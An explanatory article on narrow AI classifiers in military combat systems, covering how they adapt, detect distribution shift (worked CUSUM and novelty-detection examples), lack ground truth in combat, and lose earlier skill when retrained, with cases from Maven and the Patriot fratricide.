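# Narrow AI that adapts to changing data in combat systems: how it learns, what it can do, and why it is hard to verify

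## What it means for a combat system to adapt

An adaptive combat system is a military system whose software changes as its sensor data change, either on its own or through adjustments by engineers. The software discussed here is narrow AI, which does one bounded job, such as deciding whether a radar track is a drone, and has no general understanding of anything outside that job. It can be part of a weapon or of a combat management system, the software that joins a ship's or unit's sensors, tracks, threat ranking and weapons. Engineers can keep the AI component fixed for its whole service life or let it change with experience. Letting it change could improve its performance against new threats, but it also makes the test results behind its approval weaker evidence of how it will behave, because testers examined an earlier version.

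The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying animal species. The term refers to the range of tasks, so a narrow system can have any level of skill. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, rates as superhuman on the scale in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), but it is not competent at anything else. Likewise, a track classifier could sort tracks better than every human operator and still do far fewer kinds of tasks than a person can.

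Learning in service does not by itself make such a system less narrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the two-way split between narrow and general AI made by Morris and colleagues, who count learning new skills as a mark of generality. A classifier that gets better at recognizing drones has no new skill in that sense, because it still picks from the same short list of labels. Adaptation in a combat system is also much more modest than in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, where Kriuk (2026) uses "adaptive" for a system that performs well across diverse tasks with no tuning values set by people, and concedes that no such system exists.

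### From echo to engagement

A combat system works in a series of steps, each using the results of earlier ones. Detection separates an echo from the background noise. Tracking joins successive detections into one moving object and estimates its position and velocity. Classification gives the track a label. Threat ranking then orders the tracks by danger, using the label, speed, heading and distance. The system then recommends an action to an operator or, in some designs, engages the target by itself. Finally, it assesses whether the target fell, turned away or stopped transmitting. An early mistake can affect every later step. If the classifier labels a drone as a bird, the ranking puts it near the bottom, and the operator may never look at it.

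Learning can enter at any link, and it is separate from autonomy. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one way to carry out the task. A system can therefore use a learning classifier while a person makes every decision to fire, and a weapon that selects and engages targets without an operator may contain no learning.

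One invented example will serve throughout. A ship carries a classifier that sorts air tracks into drones, birds and light aircraft. Engineers tested it on 10,000 recorded tracks for which they had the ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each track, and it was right on 95% of them. The breakdown is just as fictional:

| True class | Recorded tracks | Classified correctly | Share correct |
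|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7,000 | 6,790 | 97% |
| Light aircraft | 2,000 | 1,920 | 96% |
| Drones | 1,000 | 790 | 79% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

In this fictional example, the ship then sails to a coast where an opponent flies a drone about as fast as a gull, slower than almost anything in the drone recordings. Real radars also have difficulty telling drones from birds. Small drones reflect radar energy much as birds do, according to experimental results cited in *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) adds that the two can match in speed and trajectory, which may cause many false alarms.

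### Why militaries want systems that change

Electronic warfare, the detection, jamming and deception of an opponent's radars and radios, is the clearest example of the problem with a fixed list. A traditional airborne system holds a library of known radars with a prepared countermeasure for each, so it must identify a radar before it can look up the response. DARPA, the US defence research agency, said it started a programme on adaptive countermeasures because this method was becoming less effective. Radars have moved from fixed analogue designs to programmable digital ones, which behave in ways that no library contains.

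John Tranquilli, an engineer at the contractor BAE Systems, distinguished unknown radars from adaptive ones in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017). An unknown radar is either missing from the library or operating outside the bounds of its entry, and analysts can deal with it, somewhat late, by adding an entry. An adaptive radar senses its surroundings and can produce a new waveform for every transmission, so an entry for it may be out of date by the next one. Tranquilli was not a neutral source, since BAE held a $13.3 million contract to develop an alternative to library lookup, but the limitation he described follows from how a lookup works.

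Fixed settings can fail against an object that transmits nothing. General Glen VanHerck, commander of the joint US–Canadian air defence command NORAD, told reporters that air-defence radars use "velocity gates" to discard slow-moving clutter, according to DefenseScoop. NORAD had set its sensors to look for long-range aircraft and had worked on detecting cruise missiles. After a Chinese surveillance balloon appeared in early 2023, NORAD lowered the gates to admit slower objects with weaker echoes, and it soon detected more objects.

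A NORAD general told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the new gate setting had probably made the later detections possible. He said it also produced more false contacts from birds and perhaps from windblown dust. VanHerck also attributed the detections to the heightened alert at the time. The episode illustrates why a combat system needs to adapt. The sensors were working, but a sensible rule about what to ignore no longer matched what was in the sky.

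### Four degrees of adaptation

"Adaptive" can describe both a radar that adjusts its threshold and a neural network that modifies itself in flight, but the two require very different testing. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of changing a trained model by six properties. Three are especially useful for combat systems: what changes, how long the change lasts and how much of the model it affects. They help separate four degrees of adaptation.

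The mildest is re-estimating a quantity inside a fixed algorithm. A tracking filter does this several times a minute or faster. It predicts where an object should be, compares the prediction with the new measurement and corrects itself:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

In this simple form, the gain K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how much the filter's designers trust the sensor relative to the prediction. With a predicted range of 5,000 metres, a measured range of 5,040 and a gain of 0.25, the new estimate is 5,010. A detection threshold can adapt in a similar way. The radar averages the echoes around a point and reports a target there only if the echo at that point exceeds the average by a set factor, so that a rough sea does not cause too many false alarms.

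The numbers change constantly here, but the rule that testers examined stays the same. The Department of Defense guidebook treats such human-written algorithms as ordinary software, to which standard test methods apply. The NORAD gates are a borderline case, since people chose the new setting by hand. If a new setting lies outside the range that testers tried, the old results are a poor guide to it.

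The second degree is updating a library of known signatures. Analysts record a new emitter, write an entry and distribute the file, but the matching program stays the same, so part of the tested system changes. Testing only the new entry is not enough, because it can change the results for signals that match existing entries. Suppose a library assigns pulse rates of 900 to 1,000 per second to a fishing boat's radar, and a new entry for a missile boat covers 980 to 1,050. A signal at 990 used to match only the fishing boat and now matches both. In a comparable technique, a language model retrieves documents from an outside store. Afdideh and colleagues treat this as a modification even though the model's parameters stay the same.

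Learning between missions, the third degree, replaces a model's parameters, the numbers that it acquires from data in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The crew brings recorded tracks home, analysts label them, engineers retrain the classifier and test it, and the ship receives the new version. Between updates the ship carries a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change in service, so each version stays fixed long enough to be tested. Each new version needs testing because ordinary retraining can change every parameter at once. A version that has improved at classifying slow drones may have become worse at classifying light aircraft, and the 95% figure applied to the previous version.

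At the fourth degree, the fielded system learns during a mission by changing its own parameters or memory. It therefore keeps changing after the last test, in response to data that no tester selected. The Department of Defense guidebook says machine-learning systems can do this and that testers should expect performance to vary over time. It calls fixed test configurations "a thing of the past" because of continuous retraining and further learning.

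The practical difference between the first degree and the fourth is how feasible it is to test the system. Mathematically, both kinds of system are fixed functions of everything their sensors have received. A learning system also follows a fixed rule for updating itself, so in principle one could test that rule and call the system unchanged. A tracking filter carries a handful of numbers with a physical meaning, such as position and speed, and discards them when the track ends, so testers can cover the plausible range. A neural network that learns at sea may carry millions of numbers with no such meaning, each shaped by the whole voyage so far, and nobody can test every possible voyage. Limiting how far the parameters may move narrows the problem, so Afdideh and colleagues distinguish bounded from unbounded cumulative change.

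There is also no sharp line between the third and fourth degrees. As updates become smaller and more frequent, retraining becomes continual learning, and if a ship receives a new version every night, its testers have only a few hours to check it. According to Afdideh and colleagues, who write mainly with medical and European AI regulation in mind, whether a change requires new approval depends on the system's purpose, its risks and the applicable rules as well as on the technical change.

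### How the data change

A test result such as 95% is an estimate from a sample. With 10,000 tracks, the statistical margin is less than half a percentage point either way. But this margin covers only random sampling error, and it assumes that future tracks come from the same source as the recorded ones. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption formally. For a track, x is the set of measurements, such as speed, height and echo strength, and y is the true class. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. If it is the same in training and in use, the average error on a large enough sample approaches the true error. This is no longer guaranteed if the distribution differs between training and use, which is called distribution shift.

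Two ways of splitting the joint distribution show what can move:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

Here P(y|x) is the probability of a class given the measurements, and P(x|y) is the probability of the measurements given the class. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that models students' learning, derives three standard kinds of shift from this identity, which also apply to radar.

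In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. During the autumn migration, for example, the ship's radar picks up far more high, slow tracks, which are still birds. The classifier had few such tracks to learn from, so it may have learned a poor rule for them. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat, which a model trained on dogs sitting on grass may not recognize as a dog.

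Label shift is a change in the mix of classes, P(y), while each class looks the same as before. Suppose the ship's next 10,000 tracks are 5,000 drones, 4,000 birds and 1,000 light aircraft. The classifier is as accurate on each class as it was, but its overall accuracy drops from 95% to 87.9% because drones, its weakest class, are now the most common.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the same measurements come to indicate something different. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* ranks it as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a classifier estimates. That paper's definition holds P(x) constant, while Tamang and colleagues let it vary and call the change semantic shift. They also use the term for the appearance of a new class, such as a fox shown to a model whose only labels are "dog" and "cat". A balloon would be an equivalent case for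 the ship. None of the ship's three labels fits a balloon, but a classifier that cannot decline to answer will still pick one.

Many shifts occur without any enemy action. Tamang and colleagues list biased collection of the training data, changes in the environment and changes in the measuring instrument. All three can affect a ship's combat system. Analysts may have dropped ambiguous tracks from the recordings because nobody could identify them, the ship may move to a different sea, and a radar upgrade may alter every echo.

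An opponent can cause any of these shifts on purpose. The same equations describe deliberate and natural shifts, but an opponent, unlike the weather, can target a classifier's weaknesses. An opponent who notices that one type of drone gets through can send more of them, so that errors that were rare in testing become common in battle. Shaping an input so that a trained model misjudges it is called evasion, and trying to influence what the system learns is called poisoning.

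Suppose the next 10,000 tracks have the original mix of classes, but 600 of the 1,000 drones are the new, slower model and the classifier labels all 600 as birds. Overall accuracy falls to about 90%, which might look like ordinary variation, but the share of drones it catches falls from 79% to about 32%.

Suppose the recordings held 4,000 birds and 20 drones among the slow tracks with small echoes, so that such a track had a 0.5% chance of being a drone. With the new drone model in use, the same band holds 4,000 birds and 608 drones, and the chance is 13%. P(x) has changed because slow tracks are more common, and P(y|x) has changed because a slow track is now more likely to be a drone. Mixed shifts like this are one reason why pure covariate shift and pure label shift have been criticized as assumptions too simple for common tasks, a criticism that *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026)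 addresses.

More learning from the same measurements would have limited benefit, because at 13%, "bird" is still the likelier answer for every track in the band. The ship can raise an alarm on all of them, but it then gets between six and seven false alarms for each drone, the same trade-off NORAD made. A better option is to measure the propellers too. Spinning propellers modulate the frequency of the returning radar signal, an effect called micro-Doppler. According to *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV*, this signature differs fairly clearly between drones and birds if the radar's frequency resolution is fine enough. Once x includes the signature, a slow track with propellers was a drone before and is still a drone now. The same aircraft that caused concept drift for a classifier using speed and echo strength therefore causes something close to plain covariate shift for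 one that also measures the propellers, which retraining on a modest number of new examples is much more likely to fix.

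## How a system notices that its data have changed

A model gives no error message when it no longer fits its surroundings. Off the new coast, the ship's classifier still sorts every track into drones, birds and light aircraft, and its output looks the same whether the labels are right or wrong. Somebody has to notice the change before engineers can retrain the classifier. Change detection can help them notice it early by comparing incoming data with data from a period when the system worked.

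The designers of a change detector choose a quantity to monitor, a statistic that summarizes its recent values as one number, a threshold for triggering an alarm, and a response to the alarm. They have no standard method for making these choices. According to Tamang and colleagues, best practice for detecting shifts in high-dimensional data, such as images, remains unsettled.

### What to monitor

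The most direct quantity to monitor is the classifier's error rate. But counting errors requires knowing what each track really was, and at sea usually nobody knows.

A program can monitor the inputs without ground truth by comparing the speeds, heights and echo strengths off the new coast with those in the test recordings. But inputs often change for harmless reasons. The autumn migration would raise an alarm even if the classifier labelled every extra bird correctly.

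The system can also monitor the classifier's confidence. Most classifiers give each label a confidence score, which should equal the probability that the label is right. The ship's software could mark a track "unsure" whenever its score is below, say, 70%, and count the unsure tracks. This needs no ground truth either, and a rise in unsure tracks is more relevant to the classifier's task than a rise in average speed. But the count is useful only if confidence drops on unfamiliar tracks.

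Operators may also notice that something is wrong. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argued that people can second-guess AI in narrow uses because they still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like. An operator who has watched gulls on radar for years might well notice an odd track before any statistic shows a change. This is harder when hundreds of tracks come in, so a running count is useful.

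### A cumulative-sum test

Suppose that 5% of tracks were uncertain in the test recordings, and that the share rises to 15% off the new coast. The simplest test counts the uncertain tracks in a recent window, such as the last 20 tracks. After the change, the window would contain three on average. But even at the old rate, about one window in thirteen contains three or more, so an alarm set to trigger at three would often be false. A longer window is less noisy but takes longer to reveal a change.

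A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from track to track instead. Each track gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at the new rate than at the old one:

unsure track: ln(0.15/0.05) = ln 3 = 1.099

any other track: ln(0.85/0.95) = −0.111

The test keeps a running sum that never goes below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score)

The system raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the sum starts at 0 and the next six tracks are "unsure", "other", "unsure", "unsure", "other" and "unsure". The sum after each track is then 1.10, 0.99, 2.09, 3.18, 3.07 and 4.17, so a threshold of 4 triggers an alarm at the sixth track.

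At the old rate the sum loses 0.051 per track on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. Without the floor at zero, 1,000 ordinary tracks would take the sum to about −51, and after a change it would take about 720 tracks to get back to zero.

At the new rate, the average gain per track is 0.15 × 1.099 − 0.85 × 0.111, or about 0.070. The delay is approximately the threshold divided by this gain. If the threshold is h, the mean number of tracks between false alarms is provably at least e^h.

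| Threshold | Tracks needed to detect the change | Guaranteed mean number of tracks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 57 | 55 |
| 7 | about 100 | about 1,097 |

With a threshold of 4, the guaranteed average number of tracks between false alarms is only about as large as the number the test needs to detect a real change. Raising the threshold to 7 delays detection by another 43 tracks but makes the guaranteed average twenty times larger, because the delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the guaranteed average grows exponentially. If the ship sees ten tracks an hour, the test with the higher threshold detects the change in about ten hours and averages at least four and a half days between false alarms.

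The guarantee is very cautious. With these scores, the true mean is above 1,000 tracks for the threshold of 4 and above 20,000 for the threshold of 7. However, all these figures assume that each track is independent of the last, and tracks from birds in the same flock are not. Four unsure tracks in a row bring the sum to 4.39, so a single confusing flock can set off the alarm with the threshold of 4.

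The scores are also based on a rise to 15%. If the share of unsure tracks rises only to 8%, the sum still tends to fall, and the alarm may not come for a very long time. The sum tends to rise only when the share is above about 9%. Designers can tune the scores to a smaller change, but each track then provides less evidence and detection takes longer.

### After the alarm

An alarm means that the share of unsure tracks has probably risen, perhaps because of a new drone, a new species of bird or a fault in the radar. The crew might first record the unsure tracks so that analysts can label them. Meanwhile, the system needs a way to handle tracks it cannot classify reliably. According to Tamang and colleagues, methods for dealing with shifted data broadly aim either to classify the data correctly anyway or to reject them.

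*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its operating assumptions fail, so that the rest of the system does not treat a doubtful label as a fact. The paper is a research agenda and does not report an experiment. The recommendation makes sense for a combat system, where threat ranking depends on the label, but it gives operators more work. At ten tracks an hour, if the share of unsure tracks rises from 5% to 15%, operators have to examine 36 of them a day instead of 12.

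A CUSUM alarm also does not show whether the old safety evidence still applies. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate a probability that it does. They first measure the errors of a camera-based estimator and put a range around each error rate. They then calculate the highest chance of a safety failure for any error rates within those ranges. Finally, they collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within those ranges.

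Suppose engineers have shown that the ship's defences are adequate if the classifier misses between 15% and 25% of drones. Off the new coast, it turns out to have missed 12 of 20. If the engineers began by treating all miss rates as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is still in that range is below 0.1%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic route-following task and on a standard toy problem in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. It reliably separated familiar conditions from changed ones. Both tasks are far simpler than air defence, and the method needs recordings from the new environment that contain the true state as well as the estimated one.

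### Confident and wrong

Change detection examines a stream of data, while novelty detection asks whether a single input resembles anything in the training data. It might seem that low confidence would answer that question already. The usual way of calculating confidence explains why it often does not. The classifier gives each label a score and converts the scores into shares:

confidence in a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

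If a slow track gets scores of 2 for bird, 0 for drone and −1 for light aircraft, the confidence in "bird" is 84%. The three confidences always add up to 100%, so "bird" can get 84% by fitting much better than the other two labels, even if it fits poorly.

Confidence can even rise as inputs become less like the training data. In the simplest classifiers, each score is a linear function of the measurements. If an object is twice as far from the point where all three scores are equal, in the same direction, its scores are twice as far apart, which in this case makes them 4, 0 and −2. Confidence in "bird" rises to 98%, even if no bird in the recordings was that slow. Neural networks are more complicated, but common designs can behave similarly far from their training data.

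A novelty detector therefore measures how far an input lies from the training examples. Suppose the birds in the recordings flew at 14 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.5. A balloon drifting at 4 metres per second is four standard deviations from the average, so a detector with its limit at three would flag it. If bird speeds follow a bell curve, the same limit would also flag about 19 of the 7,000 ordinary birds. Practical detectors combine many measurements, but they have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms.

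This detector would still not flag the opponent's new drone, because the drone's speed of 13 metres per second is less than half a standard deviation from the average bird's. Novelty detection misses a new kind of object if its measurements are familiar. Adding the micro-Doppler signature would help too, because the recordings contain hardly any tracks that combine a gull's speed with a drone's propellers.

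Without that signature, detection is slow. In the earlier example, 600 of 10,000 tracks were new drones that the classifier labelled as birds. If it did so confidently, the share of unsure tracks would stay at 5% and the CUSUM test on confidence would have no change to detect. The change would appear only in the inputs, where slow tracks with small echoes would rise from 40.2% to 46.1% of the total. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 7 would need roughly 1,000 tracks to detect that rise. By then the classifier would have labelled about 60 of the new drones as birds, and a larger gull colony would set off the same alarm.

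In 2021, an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program was far more confident than accurate when its data changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the program. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", while its own confidence was 90%.

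If confidence figures are accurate, nine in ten answers given with 90% confidence are right. Here about one in four was right, so an alarm based on low confidence would probably not have gone off. The evidence is thin, however, because the numbers come from an official's spoken remarks, and the article gives neither the number of test images nor the score under good conditions. The viewing angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so we can't tell from this account which change lowered the accuracy.

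Simpson blamed the training data, and Defense One explained why better data are hard to get. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians from more angles, but a military cannot easily photograph an opponent's missiles from every side. It may have plenty of overhead imagery but little else. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones.

### Why ground truth is scarce in combat

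Since confidence and inputs are both unreliable guides, the obvious alternative is to count actual errors. In the example, the new drones raise the error rate from 5% to about 10%. A CUSUM test on errors with a threshold of 7 would detect this after about 340 tracks, provided that someone confirms what each one was. If the crew can confirm one track in fifty, the ship has to see about 17,000 tracks, which takes ten weeks at ten tracks an hour.

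Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the checked tracks are a random sample. In combat, crews mostly learn about the targets they engage. If the ship fires only at tracks labelled as drones, its crew can find out how many of those were really birds, but not how many drones were labelled as birds. If the new drones arrived in addition to the usual traffic and the classifier missed every one, its score on engaged targets would not change.

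The true identity of an engaged target can also become known too late. During the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the Americans shot it down, killing both crew members. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a later Royal Air Force inquiry found a combination of causes, including how the Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing. Investigators could establish what the aircraft was because it belonged to an ally, but an unidentified object that falls into the sea may never be identified.

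The system's own log is a poor substitute for ground truth because its labels are the classifier's own outputs. Suppose engineers retrain the ship's classifier on its log. The log labels all 600 new drones as birds, so it shows almost no drones among the slow tracks with small echoes, when the true share is 13%. Checking the classifier against these labels would reveal no mistakes, and a new version trained on them would probably call the next slow drone a bird with even higher confidence.

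Human review only partly breaks this circle. Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models label potential targets in live video, with a box around each one, and analysts check the labels. After a strike, users can monitor its effects through sensor feeds. Analysts can reject a box around a farm vehicle, but if the model misses a tank, there is no box to check, and someone has to spot the tank independently.

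Review also takes time. GZERO Media (2026) reported that the platform's capacity rose from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, told the outlet that the process is now so fast that the ability to cross-check it is eroding. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but its figures cover speed and staffing, not errors. If analysts under time pressure approve nearly everything the software proposes, their approvals are little better as training labels than the software's own output.

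Weapons under closer human control produce another kind of record, the operator's decisions. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. When an operator refuses a target the software has picked, the disagreement is worth saving. But it is one person's judgement from a video feed, and it covers only objects that the software or the operator noticed.

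### Maven in snow, jungle and at sea

The best-known field figures on how a change of surroundings affects a military classifier also come from Maven. In 2024, its algorithms could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather but only 30% of the time in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. The figures include no score for soldiers in snow, so we cannot tell how much worse they did there. It is also unclear whether the percentages are the share of tanks found or the share of labels that were right.

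Snow changes the picture without changing what a tank is, so this is mostly covariate shift. Tamang and colleagues offer a likely explanation for such failures. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label in the training data, even one with no stable connection to the object, such as its background. Consistent with this explanation, *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These numbers are second-hand, but the drop is about as large as the one in snow.

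According to the review, the algorithms also struggled when the target itself had changed, as with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images, so even an obvious failure could take a lot of work to fix.

Models that were unprepared for new data could sometimes be fixed quickly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not ready for the country, snow or tanks, Manson said in an interview published in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The Americans collected more satellite images and had the algorithms retrained overnight on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, and the models began to find things. The column was probably unusually easy to label, since analysts already had a good idea of what was in it. They would not have that advantage when labelling a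 few drones hidden among thousands of gulls.

More recently, Manson reported that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the autonomous drones that the US military was developing. Maven's algorithms had looked for things like tanks in satellite images. Engineers adapted them to run on drones and recognize Chinese warships, and trained them on a huge amount of data from the Indo-Pacific. The algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer, which the developers demonstrated to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025. Manson blamed the disappointing results largely on late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone, so we cannot attribute them to distribution shift alone. Neither her interview nor the CSIS explainer gives an accuracy figure for 2025 or 2026 to compare with the 60% and 30%.

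Some planners would accept a cruder classifier at sea. Bateman and Manson discuss the argument that in a declared war zone, after civilian ships have had time to leave, an algorithm might only need to detect a vessel without identifying it. That is an easier task, and snow or paint should affect it less. But the system would then depend on the assumption that all civilian vessels, including fishing boats, had left, which its own sensors could not confirm.

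## How the system updates itself, and what it can lose

Suppose analysts have confirmed that some of the slow tracks off the new coast were drones. The ship's classifier will still label the next one as a bird until a person or program updates it. An update can change anything from one stored average to every parameter in the model. A larger change can correct more kinds of error, but it can also damage more of what the system already did well.

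### Five ways to update

| Method | Input | What changes | Ground truth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | New measurements | One stored number | None |
| Stored examples or class prototypes | A few labelled examples | A list kept beside the model | A label for each example |
| Small adapter | Dozens of labelled examples or more | A small set of added parameters | Usually labels |
| Gradient steps on all weights | Many labelled examples | Every parameter | Usually labels |
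| Trial and error | Actions and their results | The rule for choosing actions | A score for each result |

The running average is the mildest update:

new m = (1 − a)m + ax

Here m is the stored average, x is the new measurement, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the average moves. Suppose the ship's novelty detector stores an average bird speed of 14 metres per second and uses a = 0.01. One bird at 10 metres per second lowers the average to 13.96, and a flock of 50 such birds lowers it to 12.4. With a = 0.1, the same flock would lower it almost to 10, and earlier birds would hardly count. A low value of a keeps more of the earlier data but makes the average slower to reflect a real change. The formula applies to any x, so a drone mislabelled as a bird also shifts the average.

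A class prototype is the average of a class's examples, and the system gives each new track the label of the nearest prototype. Adding a class requires computing one new average but no retraining. Suppose the classifier used only speed, with prototypes at 14 metres per second for birds and 25 for drones. Engineers then add a second drone prototype at 13, based on a handful of confirmed tracks. The old prototypes don't change, but every track slower than 13.5 is now closest to the new one. If bird speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5, the system will now label 42% of birds as drones. A system can therefore keep everything it has stored and still get worse at old cases. A system that stores individual examples instead of averages has the same weakness, and a wrongly labelled example stays in its list until someone removes it.

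An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, W, which make up most of the model's parameters. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, engineers freeze W and train two thin tables, A and B:

new weights = W + BA

If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million weights, while a pair of thin tables of rank 8 contains 16,000. Engineers can remove the adapter to restore the original model. But while the adapter is in place, the product BA affects every input, so training on slow drones can still make the model misclassify objects it previously classified correctly, such as gulls and light aircraft.

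Training all the weights uses the same procedure on a larger scale. A loss function gives a number that is high when the model's answers are wrong. The program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − (step size) × (slope of the loss at w)

Repeating this over many examples can teach the model things that no adapter or prototype could. The typical failure is that the model loses skills it learned earlier, because the slope depends only on the examples in the current training set.

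In trial and error, or reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its estimate of how good the action is. The simplest version is again a running average, with the reward r in place of the measurement:

new value = (1 − a) × (old value) + ar

Someone or something must score the result, though nobody has to label the correct action. If a decoy earns a reward whenever a missile misses, it also gets credit for missiles that would have missed anyway. The system also has to try actions before it can learn their value.

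### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skill when a model is trained on new data, can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose both weights start at 2, and the loss on the old data is

10(w₁ − 2)² + 0.1(w₂ − 2)²

The old task thus depends on the first weight a hundred times as much as on the second. The new data require the weights to add up to 8. Ordinary gradient steps move both weights equally, to 4 and 4. This fits the new data perfectly but raises the loss on the old task from 0 to 40.4. Weights of 2.04 and 5.96 would fit the new data just as well, with a loss of only 1.6 on the old task, but nothing in the new data would lead the program to them.

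One remedy is replay, which mixes stored old cases into the new training data. Engineers would train the ship's system on gulls and light aircraft along with the new drones, so that mistakes on old or new cases would raise the loss. Replay needs storage and a representative sample of old cases, and a fielded system may have neither.

Another remedy penalizes changes to important weights. In elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, the program minimizes

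loss on new data + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of each weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight example, this would push nearly all of the change onto the second weight. The method requires no old data in service, but each new task leaves fewer weights that can move freely, and the importance estimates are reliable only near the old values.

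The last option is to leave the old weights unchanged and store new knowledge in a separate memory. The hard part then becomes retrieval, because the system must determine when the memory should override the original model.

Many developers avoid the problem by discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common way to incorporate substantial new data. This method replays all the old data and needs a data centre rather than a ship's computer.

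Researchers commonly measure forgetting as backward transfer. If a model learns T tasks in sequence, and R(j, i) is its score on task i after learning task j, then

backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

Suppose the ship's classifier learns three coasts in turn and, tested on each immediately after learning it, scores 90%, 88% and 91%. After the third coast, it scores 80% on the first and 86% on the second. Backward transfer is the average of these two changes, −10 and −2, or −6 percentage points, and a negative value means forgetting. Because it is an average, it can hide a severe loss on one task, which matters if that task is recognizing airliners.

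### When adapting ends worse than not adapting

Because ground truth is scarce in combat, methods that need no labels are especially attractive. Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using only the inputs it receives in use. A widely used method, Tent, makes small changes that increase the model's confidence in its own answers. It does this by lowering the entropy of its output:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

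Here p is the confidence in each label. In the earlier example, the classifier labeled a slow track "bird" with 84% confidence, which gives an entropy of 0.52. Raising the confidence to 98% lowers the entropy to 0.11 but leaves the label the same. If the track was a drone, the classifier is now more confident in a mistake. A model that labels everything "bird" with total confidence would have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so the objective alone does not rule out this outcome.

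*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when such methods run for a long time. It used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applied two artificial corruptions to each, such as blur and noise. One corruption slowly faded while the other grew. Each run contained 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the previous benchmark. There were three levels of difficulty, at which an unadapted model got about 34%, 17% and 2% of images right. Each level had nine runs, with different speeds and orders of corruption.

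The table gives the mean accuracy for a selection of methods on the same standard network:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimated averages only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Six of the eight existing methods tested did worse than no adaptation on both the medium and the hard runs. The mildest method never did worse than no adaptation in these tests. It only re-estimates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. The others also trained the scale and shift settings of the layers that do this rescaling. Those settings are a small fraction of the network's parameters, so limiting an update to a few parameters does not make it safe.

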